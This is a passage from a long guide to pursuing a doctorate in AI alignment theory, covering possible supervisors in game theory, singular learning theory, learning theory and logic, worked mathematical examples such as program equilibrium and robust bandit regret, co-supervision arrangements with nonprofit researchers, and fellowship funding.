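Ben Levinstein of Illinois, one of the remaining seven, wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper defends functional decision theory, the view that an agent should choose as if it were deciding what every copy of its decision procedure does. The *Journal of Philosophy* published the paper in 2020, so the subject is respectable enough for a philosophy thesis.

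Two of the panellists would still have advised against a philosophy degree. Moreno strongly favoured mathematical and computational degrees, and Lewis Hammond, who has studied both subjects, said philosophy may be easier to learn alone. Their advice is sensible for someone who wants to build safer systems, but it doesn't help much if the thesis's central argument is philosophical, as MacAskill's was.

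### Game theory at Carnegie Mellon

Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) is a direct match for alignment theory, and its papers are good models of how to write for another field. Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* proposes a game theory for highly advanced AI agents, which differ in some ways from the agents game theorists usually study.

The Cooperative AI Foundation helped set up the lab with a $500,000 grant for 2021 to 2025, and the Center on Emerging Risk Research promised another $3 million. The Foundation told prospective students to apply to Carnegie Mellon's computer science department. Conitzer also has a courtesy appointment in philosophy there and a professorship at Oxford, so an applicant should ask how he divides his time.

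Oesterheld was still a doctoral student when AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, came out in February. By October he had finished and was working at the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*. His thesis doesn't seem to be public, but in a 2023 interview with AXRP he discussed three lines of work from his doctoral years, all recognisable to a game theorist with no interest in alignment. The first was a theory of rational choice for agents that can't compute everything. The second was about how people who delegate to AI agents can change the agents' instructions without making anyone worse off. The third was about cooperation between agents that know only how similar they are.

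Philosophical ideas can go through the same process. A 2026 Cooperative AI Foundation fellow is trying to turn reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together, into a solution concept for disagreements about values. A solution concept is a rule for predicting or recommending outcomes in a game, so an economist could supervise much of that thesis.

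### Universal agents at the Australian National University

Marcus Hutter's students worked on some of the most abstract questions about agents, and several went on to alignment. His ideal agent, AIXI, averages over every computable model of the world and gives a model m a weight of about

w(m) = 2^(−K(m)),

where K(m) is the length in bits of the shortest program for m. A model that needs ten more bits gets about a thousandth of the weight. The mathematics is algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of programs.

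Jan Leike's thesis at the Australian National University (ANU), *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), included a result in agent foundations. A Bayesian player should give some probability to what the other players actually do. But if the other players are also Bayesians reasoning about that player, their behaviour may be too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe. Leike and two MIRI researchers constructed a class of hypotheses that includes agents reasoning about that same class. Tom Everitt, another of Hutter's students, wrote his ANU thesis directly on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

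It would be harder to follow them now. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* describes Hutter as a senior researcher at DeepMind in London and an honorary professor at the Australian National University (ANU). ANU's *Intelligent Systems* still listed him as honorary in July 2026. An applicant should assume that the main supervisor would have to be someone with a regular ANU post. Patrik Haslum, who helps run the group's research degrees, is probably the right person to ask.

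### Singular learning theory in mathematics

Singular learning theory uses geometry to study models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Its main developer was the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. After n training examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the region of parameters with the lowest value of roughly

nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the region's complexity. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A but a learning coefficient 5 higher. After 1,000 examples, B's better fit is worth 10 and its complexity costs about 35, so the learner prefers A. After 10,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 46, and the learner switches to B. If A is what the developers tested and B behaves differently in unfamiliar situations, the switch matters for safety.

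*Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, asks whether learning coefficients measured during training could predict sudden changes in honesty. Answering that requires experiments as well as proofs. Large networks don't train as exact Bayesian learners, so a thesis would have to justify applying the formula to them. Zachary Furman, who has worked on such measurements, compares the theory to thermodynamics, which helped engineers make steam power safe (Future of Life Institute, *Zachary Furman*).

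Murfet's departure leaves Melbourne without its best-known supervisor for this kind of thesis. Thomas Quella co-supervised Liam Carroll's master's thesis there, on phase transitions in neural networks, so he is worth asking. Elsewhere, the student could look for a statistician who works on Bayesian model selection or an algebraic geometer who works on singularities. With a geometer, the student may also need a co-supervisor who knows some machine learning.

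### Computational learning theory

Computational learning theorists study what an algorithm can learn with limited data and computing time, so they are a good match for Vanessa Kosoy's agenda on agents with limited computing power. A real agent can't use Hutter's prior, because no program can compute K(m) for every m. UK AISI restates part of the problem as finding a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses and lets an agent compute its best plan and expected regret in polynomial time. A learning theorist could work on that without an opinion on Kosoy's larger aims.

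The agenda includes other questions in this style, such as whether an agent can decline unsafe questions while keeping its total regret bounded, and whether one can prove a limit on how fast a model forgets its safety constraints during further training. Learning theorists already study both abstention and forgetting, so the student could build on existing literature.

Nika Haghtalab at Berkeley and Elad Hazan at Princeton are obvious people to try, especially Hazan, since two of his students have received funding to explore alignment.

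### Logic and category theory

Some questions in agent foundations are already questions in logic. Let T be the theory in which an agent proves things, and let □A mean that T proves A. Before handing over to a successor that also reasons in T, a cautious agent might want a proof that whatever the successor proves is true. It would need

□A → A

for every statement A. By Löb's theorem, however, T proves this only for statements that T already proves. If T proved it for every A, then T would prove everything, including falsehoods. So the agent can't justify trusting its successor in this way. Logicians have long studied how one theory can vouch for another, and could supervise a search for a weaker kind of trust.

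Category theory, which describes mathematical objects through the maps between them, is a looser match. Scott Garrabrant has used it to describe how an agent and its environment can be divided in different ways. The *Ph.D. Alumni* list from Carnegie Mellon University's philosophy department includes Patrick Walsh's thesis, *Categorical Characterization of Accessible Domains* (2019), which Wilfried Sieg supervised. The thesis is evidence that a philosophy department can examine work in category theory, though it isn't about alignment. A student would need to ask whether Sieg still takes students.

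### A worked restatement

Suppose a student wants to know how an agent should choose when other agents can predict what it will do. This is a central question about embedded agents, but it is too vague to prove anything about, and few professors would agree to supervise it in that form.

The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a precise version in 2004. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma each submit a program to play for them. Each program can read the other's code before it cooperates or defects. Both players get 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, its player gets 0 and the other gets 3. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

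Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two copies are in equilibrium, but one extra space in either program's code makes both defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposes a more robust program. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

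Two such programs always cooperate. Each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without simulating anything, and then every program up the chain copies it. This takes 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05.

To check the equilibrium, suppose one player submits some other program, which always finishes and cooperates with probability r against Oesterheld's. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)r. In this game, a player's payoff is 1, plus 2 if the other program cooperates, minus 1 if their own does. The player therefore expects

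1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)r) − r = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

As long as ε is below one half, this is highest when r is 1, where the payoff is 2, so no program can do better than cooperating. With ε at 0.05, for example, a program that always defects gets only 1.1.

A game theorist could check this in a few minutes. The student still has to know how much of the original question it answers.

| In the original question | In the program game | Kept? |
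| --- | --- | --- |
| Others respond to how the agent reasons | Each program reads the other's code | Yes |
| The agent has limited computing power | The simulations end, but they cost the players nothing | Partly |
| The agent has to work out who else is like it | Each program receives the other's exact code | No |
| The agent reasons about itself | A person chooses the program beforehand | No |
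| The agent can change itself or build a successor | The code is fixed | No |

So the restatement keeps the part about other agents but loses most of the part about being embedded. It also has ordinary game-theoretic weaknesses. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and Oesterheld's program cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could exploit that program by defecting.

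Later chapters can recover some of what is missing. Oesterheld's work on similarity replaces exact code with a rough measure of how alike the agents are. His original program doesn't generally work with three or more players, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, which he wrote with Emery Cooper and Conitzer, addresses that problem. But a series of chapters like these might never lead back to an agent that reasons about itself. At the start, the student should list what is missing and decide which part the thesis will try to recover.

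### The dispute over topic match

At the 2021 panel, Casper said students can put too much weight on finding a supervisor who explicitly works on safety, rather than a good supervisor. He thought many academics already do relevant research without calling it safety, and that their papers differ from safety papers mainly in how they frame the problem. He also said the other people in a lab matter a lot. Moreno, whose own university had almost nobody who knew about AI safety, wanted a supervisor who would protect students from burnout and let them attend safety events.

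Hammond recommended prioritizing good, important advisors fairly strongly over safety relevance, but he was talking about undergraduates preparing for their next application. He added that postdocs may do most of the supervising in a busy professor's lab.

This advice suits experimental work better than theory. A paper on debugging a neural network may well count as a safety paper if its introduction is changed, but few departments have anyone who works on problems close to how an agent can trust its successor. Three of the four panellists also had supervisors who knew the subject. Casper's supervisor, for example, was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on the off-switch game.

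The comments on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) contain a sharper argument against relying on academia at all. The main critic appears to be Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as TsviBT. He warned newcomers that research on current AI systems is "inevitably streetlighting", meaning that people search where the light is good instead of where the answer is. He wanted funders to back promising young people to work on the core problems independently.

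Apparently it was Ryan Kidd, one of the report's authors, who replied that this sounded like funding more exploratory doctorates. He quoted an essay by Adam Gleave, the founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Gleave argued that a doctorate gives three to five years of funding and, with a hands-off advisor, enough time for two or more ambitious, risky agendas. An advisor also wants the student to do well, and the pressure to publish teaches the student to write clearly. Kidd doubted that stipends alone would work without mentorship and useful feedback.

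Benson-Tilsen answered that such freedom helps only people who can ignore what everyone around them thinks, including their funders and advisors. He thought no journal or professor could yet judge success on the core problems. He also distrusted fellowships that ask an advisor to confirm support for the student's safety research, because a professor who wants the money has a reason to say yes. He knew something about roughly a dozen of the professors on the Future of Life Institute's list, and guessed that one and a half of them would really support an exploratory student, counting David Krueger as 0.7.

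Another commenter thought academic incentives constantly push students to publish one more variation on a familiar pattern. This commenter would recommend three or four people on the list if they agreed from the start that the work would be exploratory and lead to few or no publications. A doctorate might still make sense for the student because it is one of the few sources of stable funding, even if it is a bad use of a funder's money.

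Kidd responded to the worry about incentives by saying that outside funding reduces an advisor's power over the student, and that students can work in offices full of safety researchers. But the examiners still have to recognise the thesis as a contribution to their field, and neither measure changes that.

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Someone in the discussion suggested category theory professors as advisors for some of MIRI's research. Benson-Tilsen conceded that a student with good taste might do good related work in probability, logic or philosophy of mind, in a department open to new ideas. The other critic could imagine a mathematics doctorate being more useful than one in machine learning. For a thesis in theory, then, a logician who has never thought about alignment may be a better supervisor than a machine learning professor who works on it.

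More recent writing hasn't settled the matter. In Transformer, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and students' demand for advisors has pushed some language researchers into interpretability. So more professors may be willing to supervise safety, though not necessarily theory. The article also reports complaints that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods, a mistake that a supervisor from the older field would have prevented. But Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center points out that someone who expects AGI within two years may think there is no time to write papers.

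Benson-Tilsen's side also has a problem. A commenter on John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) observed that if good work stays illegible for years, it is hard to decide whom to fund. Writing as tsvibt in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that researchers often have to defer to others, but warns that deference has many dangers. A student without a supervisor still defers to somebody, perhaps to the most confident person on a forum.

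Nobody in the dispute counted theses. The Oxford cases support Casper's side, since Carey, Skalse and Cohen all kept their alignment questions under supervisors from other fields. But they arrived with questions and contacts, and a search for alignment theses would miss students whose topics drifted away from alignment. Drift can also happen under an alignment supervisor, as it seems to have with Hanlin Zhu at Berkeley.

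A good supervisor in another field therefore seems a reasonable choice for a student who already has a precise question and an alignment researcher to talk to. For a student who has neither, it matters much more that the supervisor's research is close to the thesis topic.

### Signs that a match is failing

The alignment question usually disappears from a thesis gradually. It may start as the subject of a chapter, then become a paragraph of motivation, and finally a sentence in the conclusion. Every six months, the student can check which theorems in the latest draft would be different if nobody cared about alignment. If none would, the thesis has become one in the supervisor's field. This isn't always bad, since Hammond knew people who planned to do safety work only after their doctorates, but the student should choose it deliberately.

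Having nobody nearby who can check the central argument is more dangerous. A supervisor may approve a draft because the writing is clear and the student seems confident. A simple test is for the student to ask the supervisor what goes wrong without one of the assumptions. In the program game, someone who has followed the proof can say that ε must be below one half, because above that a player does better by defecting. If the supervisor can't answer a question like this about the main theorem, the student needs to bring in an outside expert before building another chapter on it.

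## Arranging co-supervision with a nonprofit researcher

A student whose supervisor can't check the central argument of the thesis may well find someone who can at a nonprofit. That researcher can serve as a formally appointed co-supervisor, an outside member of the thesis committee, or an external mentor with no appointment. Formal appointments seem to be very rare in alignment theory. Most students known to have had help from a nonprofit researcher got it by working with the researcher on papers or short projects.

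### The three arrangements

| | Co-supervisor | Outside committee member | External mentor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves | A faculty board, degree committee or dean | The graduate school, after the department nominates the person | Nobody, though the supervisor of record should agree |
| What the outsider may sign or examine | May share formal supervision, but usually can't examine in Britain | Helps to examine the thesis and decide whether it passes | Signs nothing, and may have too close a connection to examine |
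| If the nonprofit closes | The appointment may continue if the person is willing | The person may stay on, but the student should tell the graduate school | The help depends entirely on goodwill |

At Cambridge, the Degree Committee appoints the supervisory team (University of Cambridge, 2025). Under the university's *Framework for PGR supervisors*, which the psychology department publishes, the main supervisor is normally internal, but the committee can agree to an external secondary supervisor. The limits on student numbers apply only to main supervisors, so a professor who has reached the limit could still be a secondary supervisor. At the University of Leicester, someone from outside the university can be a third supervisor if the Dean of the Doctoral College approves.

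Oxford's science division may be stricter than its humanities division. According to the university, co-supervisors in the science division normally include associate professors, senior research staff and research fellows based at Oxford. A computer science student should ask whether a nonprofit employee would need an exception.

A co-supervisor who changes employer doesn't have to give up the appointment. St Mary's University's *Supervision Policy for Postgraduate Research Degrees* gives, as one reason for having an external supervisor, that a supervisor has taken a job elsewhere and agreed to continue. But the policy also requires the faculty to consider whether it can hold an external supervisor to their obligations. That concern is reasonable, because a co-supervisor whose nonprofit has just closed may be busy looking for work.

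Committee members have more formal power. At UC San Diego, a doctoral committee conducts the qualifying examination and supervises the dissertation. Under the University of Oregon's *Dissertation Committee Policy*, in force since July 2026, the committee also decides whether the dissertation is acceptable and conducts the final examination. So in the United States one person can both guide a thesis and judge it, which British rules usually prevent.

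An outsider normally can't chair the committee. UC Riverside's *Non-Senate Participation on Oral Qualifying Exam, Dissertation and Thesis Committees* (2022) requires the chair to be at least an employee of the university. A nonprofit researcher can join as an ordinary member if the student's graduate advisor sends a CV and a justification to the Graduate Division and it approves. Students often form their committees a year or more into the degree, so the researcher may join too late to help choose a problem.

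An external mentor is the easiest to arrange. Some universities also have a role between mentor and co-supervisor, such as the "adviser" in De Montfort University's *Nomination and appointment of supervisors*, who contributes specialised knowledge or a link with an outside organisation. Such a role is worth asking for because it puts the mentor's name on the university's records.

A researcher who mentors the student regularly may be ineligible to examine the thesis. The University of York's *Policy on the appointment of PGR examiners* (2025) requires every examiner to be independent and have no known conflict of interest, which would probably exclude someone who has met the student every week. Canterbury Christ Church University's *External Examiners for Research Degrees* also calls for a significant academic career, which could rule out an independent researcher who has never met the student.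 If only three or four people understand a topic, the student should decide early which of them to keep as a possible examiner.

### Known cases

There doesn't seem to be a public record of anyone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ALTER, Timaeus or FAR.AI formally co-supervising a doctoral thesis in alignment theory. Universities don't always publish co-supervisors' names, so there may be a few cases that aren't public.

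The clearest informal case is Jan Leike's thesis at the Australian National University, which includes his result with two MIRI researchers on agents that reason about each other. The general question, known as the grain of truth problem, is how to find a natural class of strategies containing one that can learn well against the whole class. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes this problem as still open, so another student could take it up.

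Johannes Treutlein had similar help at Berkeley, where his paper on forecasts followed up on his MATS work with Evan Hubinger of MIRI.

The Causal Incentives Working Group, which Ryan Carey co-founded, gave him colleagues who worked on the same questions as his Oxford thesis. The group is a collaboration between people at several institutions, including Google DeepMind, and doesn't employ anyone itself. A student who joined a group like this would still have to ask one of its members to co-supervise.

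Timaeus comes close to offering a case of formal co-supervision, but its best-documented example is a master's thesis. Daniel Murfet supervised Liam Carroll at the University of Melbourne while on staff there, and Timaeus now partly funds Carroll's research post, according to the Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at Melbourne, uses singular learning theory and methods from quantum field theory to study what neural networks compute. He has spoken at alignment conferences, but his website doesn't name a supervisor. He would be a good person to ask how supervision in this area works since Murfet left.

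Two organisations use the name ALTER. One is the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, and MATS listed Vanessa Kosoy as a member of its executive board in 2024. The other, the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, offers support to researchers on learning-theoretic alignment, but its short public description doesn't mention doctoral students. FAR.AI's research is mostly experimental, so a student writing a theoretical thesis is less likely to find a co-supervisor there.

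### An Oxford programme with outside co-supervisors

The University of Oxford's centre for doctoral training in the fundamentals of AI is linked to the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT), a research organisation in Oxford. According to the university's *Supervision*, the centre encourages students to add co-supervisors from EIT, though the main supervisor is expected to come from a pool of about 50 Oxford academics.

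Students do two ten-week exploratory projects, usually with different supervisors, before they choose a thesis project. They should then meet their supervisor at least once every two weeks on average. The available supervisors include Alessandro Abate, Michael Wooldridge and Robin Evans, three of the four Oxford supervisors with a topic match in the earlier comparison, and Varun Kanade, who works on computational learning theory. A student could therefore try two possible supervisors for alignment theory in 20 weeks, which is a much better test than an interview.

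The centre allocates supervisors and can't always give students the one they prefer. It also plans to update the pool to reflect new application areas at EIT, so EIT's co-supervisors may be more useful for applied projects than for agent foundations. The centre allows co-supervisors from elsewhere in Oxford, but it doesn't mention any from outside organisations other than EIT. No alignment nonprofit seems to have a comparable arrangement with a university.

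### Kosoy's mentorship

Kosoy has tried several ways of training people for the learning-theoretic agenda, the attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power.

| When | What Kosoy offered | What came of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2022 | Mentoring through MATS | Several write-ups, and one scholar took a long-term position on the agenda |
| 2023 | An internship in Israel | Postponed indefinitely because of the war |
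| Winter 2023 | Another MATS track | More write-ups, though it isn't clear how many |
| Summer 2025 | A three-month programme for two to four people | Cancelled for lack of funding |

The first three rows come mostly from *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, Kosoy's announcement of the 2023 track. The 2025 plan was the most relevant to doctoral students. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, wrote that the typical applicant would be a PhD student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science. Applicants needed to have proved non-trivial original theorems and would have to solve a set of mathematical problems. Those accepted would get a stipend, a weekly video call and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe.

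Each participant would choose a project from Kosoy's list. Most projects would involve explaining an existing idea from the agenda in more detail or more rigorously, perhaps with proofs of a few basic results. Kosoy could already cite five such projects by former MATS scholars.

Kosoy said that interest had been "modest" even before the funding fell through. That is surprising if many students want this kind of supervision, but the requirements may have excluded most of them, and applying took some effort. Vinayak Pathak asked in the comments to see the project list before deciding whether to apply. Another commenter had put off deciding until after a course on learning theory. After cancelling the programme, Kosoy referred people to the PIBBSS Fellowship, which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety.

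The programme never ran, but Pathak, who had shown interest in it, did end up working on the agenda. Pathak is now a co-author of Kosoy's and works with Kosoy's small research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL).

CORAL has also had trouble paying for new people. Kosoy's proposal on the funding site Manifund, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, was to hire and train a third researcher alongside Kosoy and Alex Appel, but it raised no money. Five sources had covered the previous year's costs of about $400,000, and two of them, MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, had paid Kosoy directly instead of the group.

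### What a short programme can replace

Kosoy's 2025 programme would have lasted 13 weeks, about 5% of a five-year doctorate, but its weekly calls would have equalled more than two years of meetings at the Oxford humanities division's minimum of six a year. In 13 weeks, a student could learn a new subject, write a first draft and find out whether the agenda suits them.

A student could also leave a programme like MATS with a thesis proposal. In the summer of 2023, scholars in the MATS research phase had to submit a research plan, and many then applied to an extension phase. A student who has written such a plan and had an expert criticise it can approach a professor with a specific project.

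MATS has some evidence that its short programmes help, though little of it concerns theory. It reported that scholars in the winter of 2023–24 saw mentorship and finding collaborators as smaller obstacles to a career in alignment by the end of the programme, but funding as a larger one. Interpretability featured in 52% of the presentations. The 2024 extension phase had 36 scholars and lasted four months. MATS reported that 75% of scholars published their results in some form, including forum posts and code as well as papers.

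MATS alumni seem to value the contacts more than the teaching. In MATS Selection Analysis' *Where do MATS alumni go?*, survey respondents credited professional connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills. Respondents volunteered and were probably the keener alumni, so the survey can't show how well a typical scholar did.

A short programme can't help much with the third year of a doctorate, when a student may discover that the thesis's main definition doesn't work. By then the mentor may have a new group of scholars or a new job. Before the programme ends, the student should ask whether the mentor would read a draft every few months, which is a small enough request for a busy person to accept.

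Someone who can't get a place can still prepare alone. Kosoy has published a *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, and *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment* has recordings, notes and homework from a course for people who want to work on the agenda. The organisers had no plans to run the course again.

### From first contact to a written agreement

Papers from the past year are a good starting point for finding a researcher, because staff pages go out of date quickly in this field. In 2024, MATS listed Kosoy at MIRI and ALTER, but the October 2026 paper with Pathak lists Kosoy at CORAL and the mathematics faculty of the Technion, a university in Haifa. The paper doesn't give Kosoy's post there. If the post allows formal supervision, Kosoy meets the Technion's eligibility condition, but Oxford and Berkeley would still require an internal supervisor.

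The next step is to test the match on a project of a few weeks, before asking anyone to commit for several years. The paper with Pathak would suit this well. It concerns bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only what the chosen arm produces. In the paper's version, a hypothesis gives a range of possible behaviour for each arm, and an adversary chooses within that range.

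The value of an arm is the average reward it gives in the worst case. If V is the value of the best arm under the true hypothesis, the regret after T rounds is

T · V − (the learner's expected total reward).

Suppose arm A gives between 0.4 and 0.9 on average and arm B gives 0.5. Then V is 0.5, and a learner who always picks B has no regret, even if A would have given 0.9 every time. Measured against the best arm in hindsight, the learner's regret in that case would be 0.4 per round. Measuring regret against the worst case makes it possible to prove guarantees for learners that can't fully describe their environment, which is common when the environment contains other agents.

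The simpler of their two algorithms plays the same arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. Longer blocks give more accurate averages, but each wrong guess costs a whole block. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

n + T/√n.

The student could explain where each term comes from and find the block length that balances them, which is T^(2/3). With a million rounds, each block is 10,000 rounds long and both terms are 10,000. The paper's better algorithm has regret that grows like √T, which is 1,000 before constants and logarithms. The paper also shows that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is likely to exist. A harder exercise would be to drop one assumption and find the step in the proof that fails.

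Two or three weeks of this would show the mentor whether the student can find a gap in an argument. The student would learn how quickly the mentor replies and whether the comments help. The topic also divides well between two supervisors, because any good learning theorist could check the proofs and Kosoy could judge whether a new theorem matters for the agenda.

Then the student should take the result to the intended supervisor of record. A few pages of mathematics, with the mentor's comments, will probably persuade a professor more easily than a description of the field. The professor will want to know how much extra work the arrangement involves and who will deal with problems. It also helps to settle whether the professor wants a formal co-supervisor, since some may prefer an informal mentor they don't have to manage.

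For a formal appointment, the student or supervisor has to explain which expertise the university lacks. At Berkeley, "developed the theory of robust bandits that this thesis extends" is a much stronger reason than "works on AI alignment", since Russell does that too. The student should also ask how long the researcher expects to be available. For comparison, Cambridge normally expects a main supervisor to be able to stay for four years, according to its *Supervisor eligibility (doctoral students)*.

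The three people should then put their agreement in writing, even if the university doesn't require it. The University of Canterbury's *Supervisory Agreement*, from New Zealand, is a useful model because it sets out each supervisor's role and has a separate section for outsiders. A page is enough, as long as it covers these points:

- Meetings: for example, an hour every two weeks with the mentor, a joint meeting with both supervisors every term, and comments on drafts within three weeks.
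- Authorship: who will be an author of each planned paper, in what order, and how the student will record who proved what. Joar Skalse's thesis is a good example, since he stated which theorems he had proved alone.
- Publication: whether the nonprofit can delay a paper or a chapter, and for how long.
- Disagreements: the supervisor of record should have the last word on what the thesis needs in order to pass. The student should be free to drop the mentor's problem, and the mentor to withdraw from a paper.

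Publication needs the most care. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that highly secretive work at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out, and that secrecy slows research by removing feedback. A doctoral student can't work that way, because the examiners have to read the thesis. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 by people from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, plans to publish openly by default, but it will first review work for dual use, meaning results that could also help build dangerous systems. The agreement should cover what happens if a review is still going on when the thesis is due.

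The student should also keep copies of proofs and comments outside the nonprofit's own Slack workspace, which may disappear if the organisation closes.

### Whether co-supervision relieves the shortage

A student with a nonprofit co-supervisor still takes up a university place, but more places become suitable, because a statistician or learning theorist who couldn't guide an alignment thesis alone may be able to do it with help. There are many such professors, so the limit becomes the number of nonprofit theorists with time to spare.

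CORAL has at least three researchers, and Resolution has an agent foundations team of five. If each of these eight people guided one doctoral student at a time, and degrees took five years, they could take on

8 × 1 ÷ 5 = 1.6 new students a year.

That matches the earlier estimate for eight professors who give a quarter of their places to alignment theory, so co-supervision could roughly double the number of students who get expert guidance. The co-supervision estimate leaves out theorists at other nonprofits, such as the Alignment Research Center, but it also assumes that all eight nonprofit researchers are willing. If only the three at CORAL were willing, the figure would be 0.6 a year.

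The team at Resolution may not be willing to co-supervise yet. In its launch announcement, Resolution wrote that it doesn't currently plan to recruit or develop people who still need substantial mentorship, and that it might reduce opportunities for them. It also asked for ideas on how to create positions for younger researchers with their own agendas. However, Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that research directors have a lot of freedom over hiring and that the agent foundations team plans to take interns and junior researchers later. A student should therefore write to a team member about a specific problem rather than rely on the general policy.

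Nonprofits also recruit from the same small group of researchers as universities. Murfet, who gave up tenure at Melbourne, is now one of Resolution's founders. More professors may follow him, because Resolution pays well above academic norms, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Under the earlier assumptions, a professor opens 0.8 places a year, while a nonprofit researcher who guides one student at a time helps only 0.2 new students a year.

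This kind of help can end suddenly. At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant. MIRI (2024) explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group whose money MIRI would handle, but decided against both.

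Abram Demski wrote that the decision process, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, so any student he was guiding would have had less of his attention for months before the team closed. By August he had been out of work for over a month and had set up a page for small monthly donations. A commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then on offer to make a salary. But he kept working on the same problem, the question of when one intelligence can trust another, so an informal mentorship could have survived.

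Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat are now at Resolution with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. Their current projects include trust between agents, how minds form concepts, and better foundations for game theory, and each could supply thesis problems. Resolution's funding looks secure for now, with a grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, but all the money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

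The team's priorities could also change. Gillen thinks most AI safety work, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that work to delay it is generally more important. MIRI's leaders gave a similar reason for ending their support. Anyone who wants a team member's help with a five-year degree should ask what that person would do if they came to expect superintelligence within two years.

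So many theorists have joined Resolution that a student with one mentor from MIRI's old team and another from Timaeus may now have both mentors there. A backup mentor at CORAL or a university would be safer.

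## Paying for the degree and keeping a supervisor to the end

None of the best-known funders of alignment research seems to be offering new doctoral students money for both fees and living costs in autumn 2026. Most students who start in 2027 will therefore live on money from their university, a government or a professor's grant. The source of that money affects what they can write about and what happens to them if their supervisor leaves.

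### How the money limits the topic

A professor who wins a grant has promised the funder particular results, and a student living on that grant usually has to help produce them. The Alignment Project's terms are fairly strict. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), funders normally pay monthly in arrears, after reports on milestones, and may want a partial refund if a project is left unfinished without a valid reason. Under those terms, a professor can't easily let a student spend a year studying whether an agent can trust its successor.

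This does no harm if the grant and the thesis are about the same thing. But thesis questions often change in the second year, and a grant's milestones are much harder to change.

A student with a personal fellowship needs the professor's time but not their grant money, so the professor can accept a topic they find interesting but wouldn't fund. A stipend of $40,000 a year for five years comes to $200,000, not counting tuition. But the funder will have its own conditions on the topic, and the professor still has to want to supervise it. Teaching assistantships don't restrict the topic, but they take up hours every week.

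### The Vitalik Buterin fellowship

The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship has been the most generous of these awards. The Future of Life Institute closed its latest round in November 2025 and has no date for another. Fellows get tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for research costs such as travel and computing. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes the stipend as whatever the student's programme pays, up to $40,000, so some fellows may get less. A typical Berkeley doctorate takes slightly longer than five years, though the Institute can extend the funding.

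In the 2024 round, according to *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, every advisor had to confirm that they would support the student's work on AI existential safety. First-year students in departments with rotations needed this confirmation from only one professor. Fellows who changed advisor needed the same confirmation from the new one for the fellowship to continue, so a fellow who lost an advisor could also lose the funding.

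The Future of Life Institute lists 17 doctoral fellows, eight from 2022 and nine from the four classes since. The list doesn't give their topics, but at least two, Johannes Treutlein and Caspar Oesterheld, have done substantial work in alignment theory. That is 12% of the total, or one theorist every two and a half years. The real share is probably somewhat higher, but even so, the pause has probably reduced the number of funded students in alignment theory by less than one a year.

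If the programme reopens with the same definition of existential safety research, a thesis in agent foundations could qualify, because the definition includes formalisms that help analyse advanced AI systems. A proposal for a thesis on regret bounds would have to explain how the theorem fits into a plan for reducing existential risk, because the Institute doesn't automatically count work that makes AI systems more competent. One of its examples of such work is creating agents that can optimise objectives in environments they only partly observe.

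Fellows must also agree that if, within two years of finishing the fellowship, they join a company that is racing to build AGI and not pushing for strong binding regulation, they will donate half their gross pay, including stock options. The Institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. It wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest, which is a reasonable aim, but these companies employ many of the people who work on alignment. The condition is a serious cost for a student who expects to join one of them.

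### What the Cooperative AI Foundation now pays

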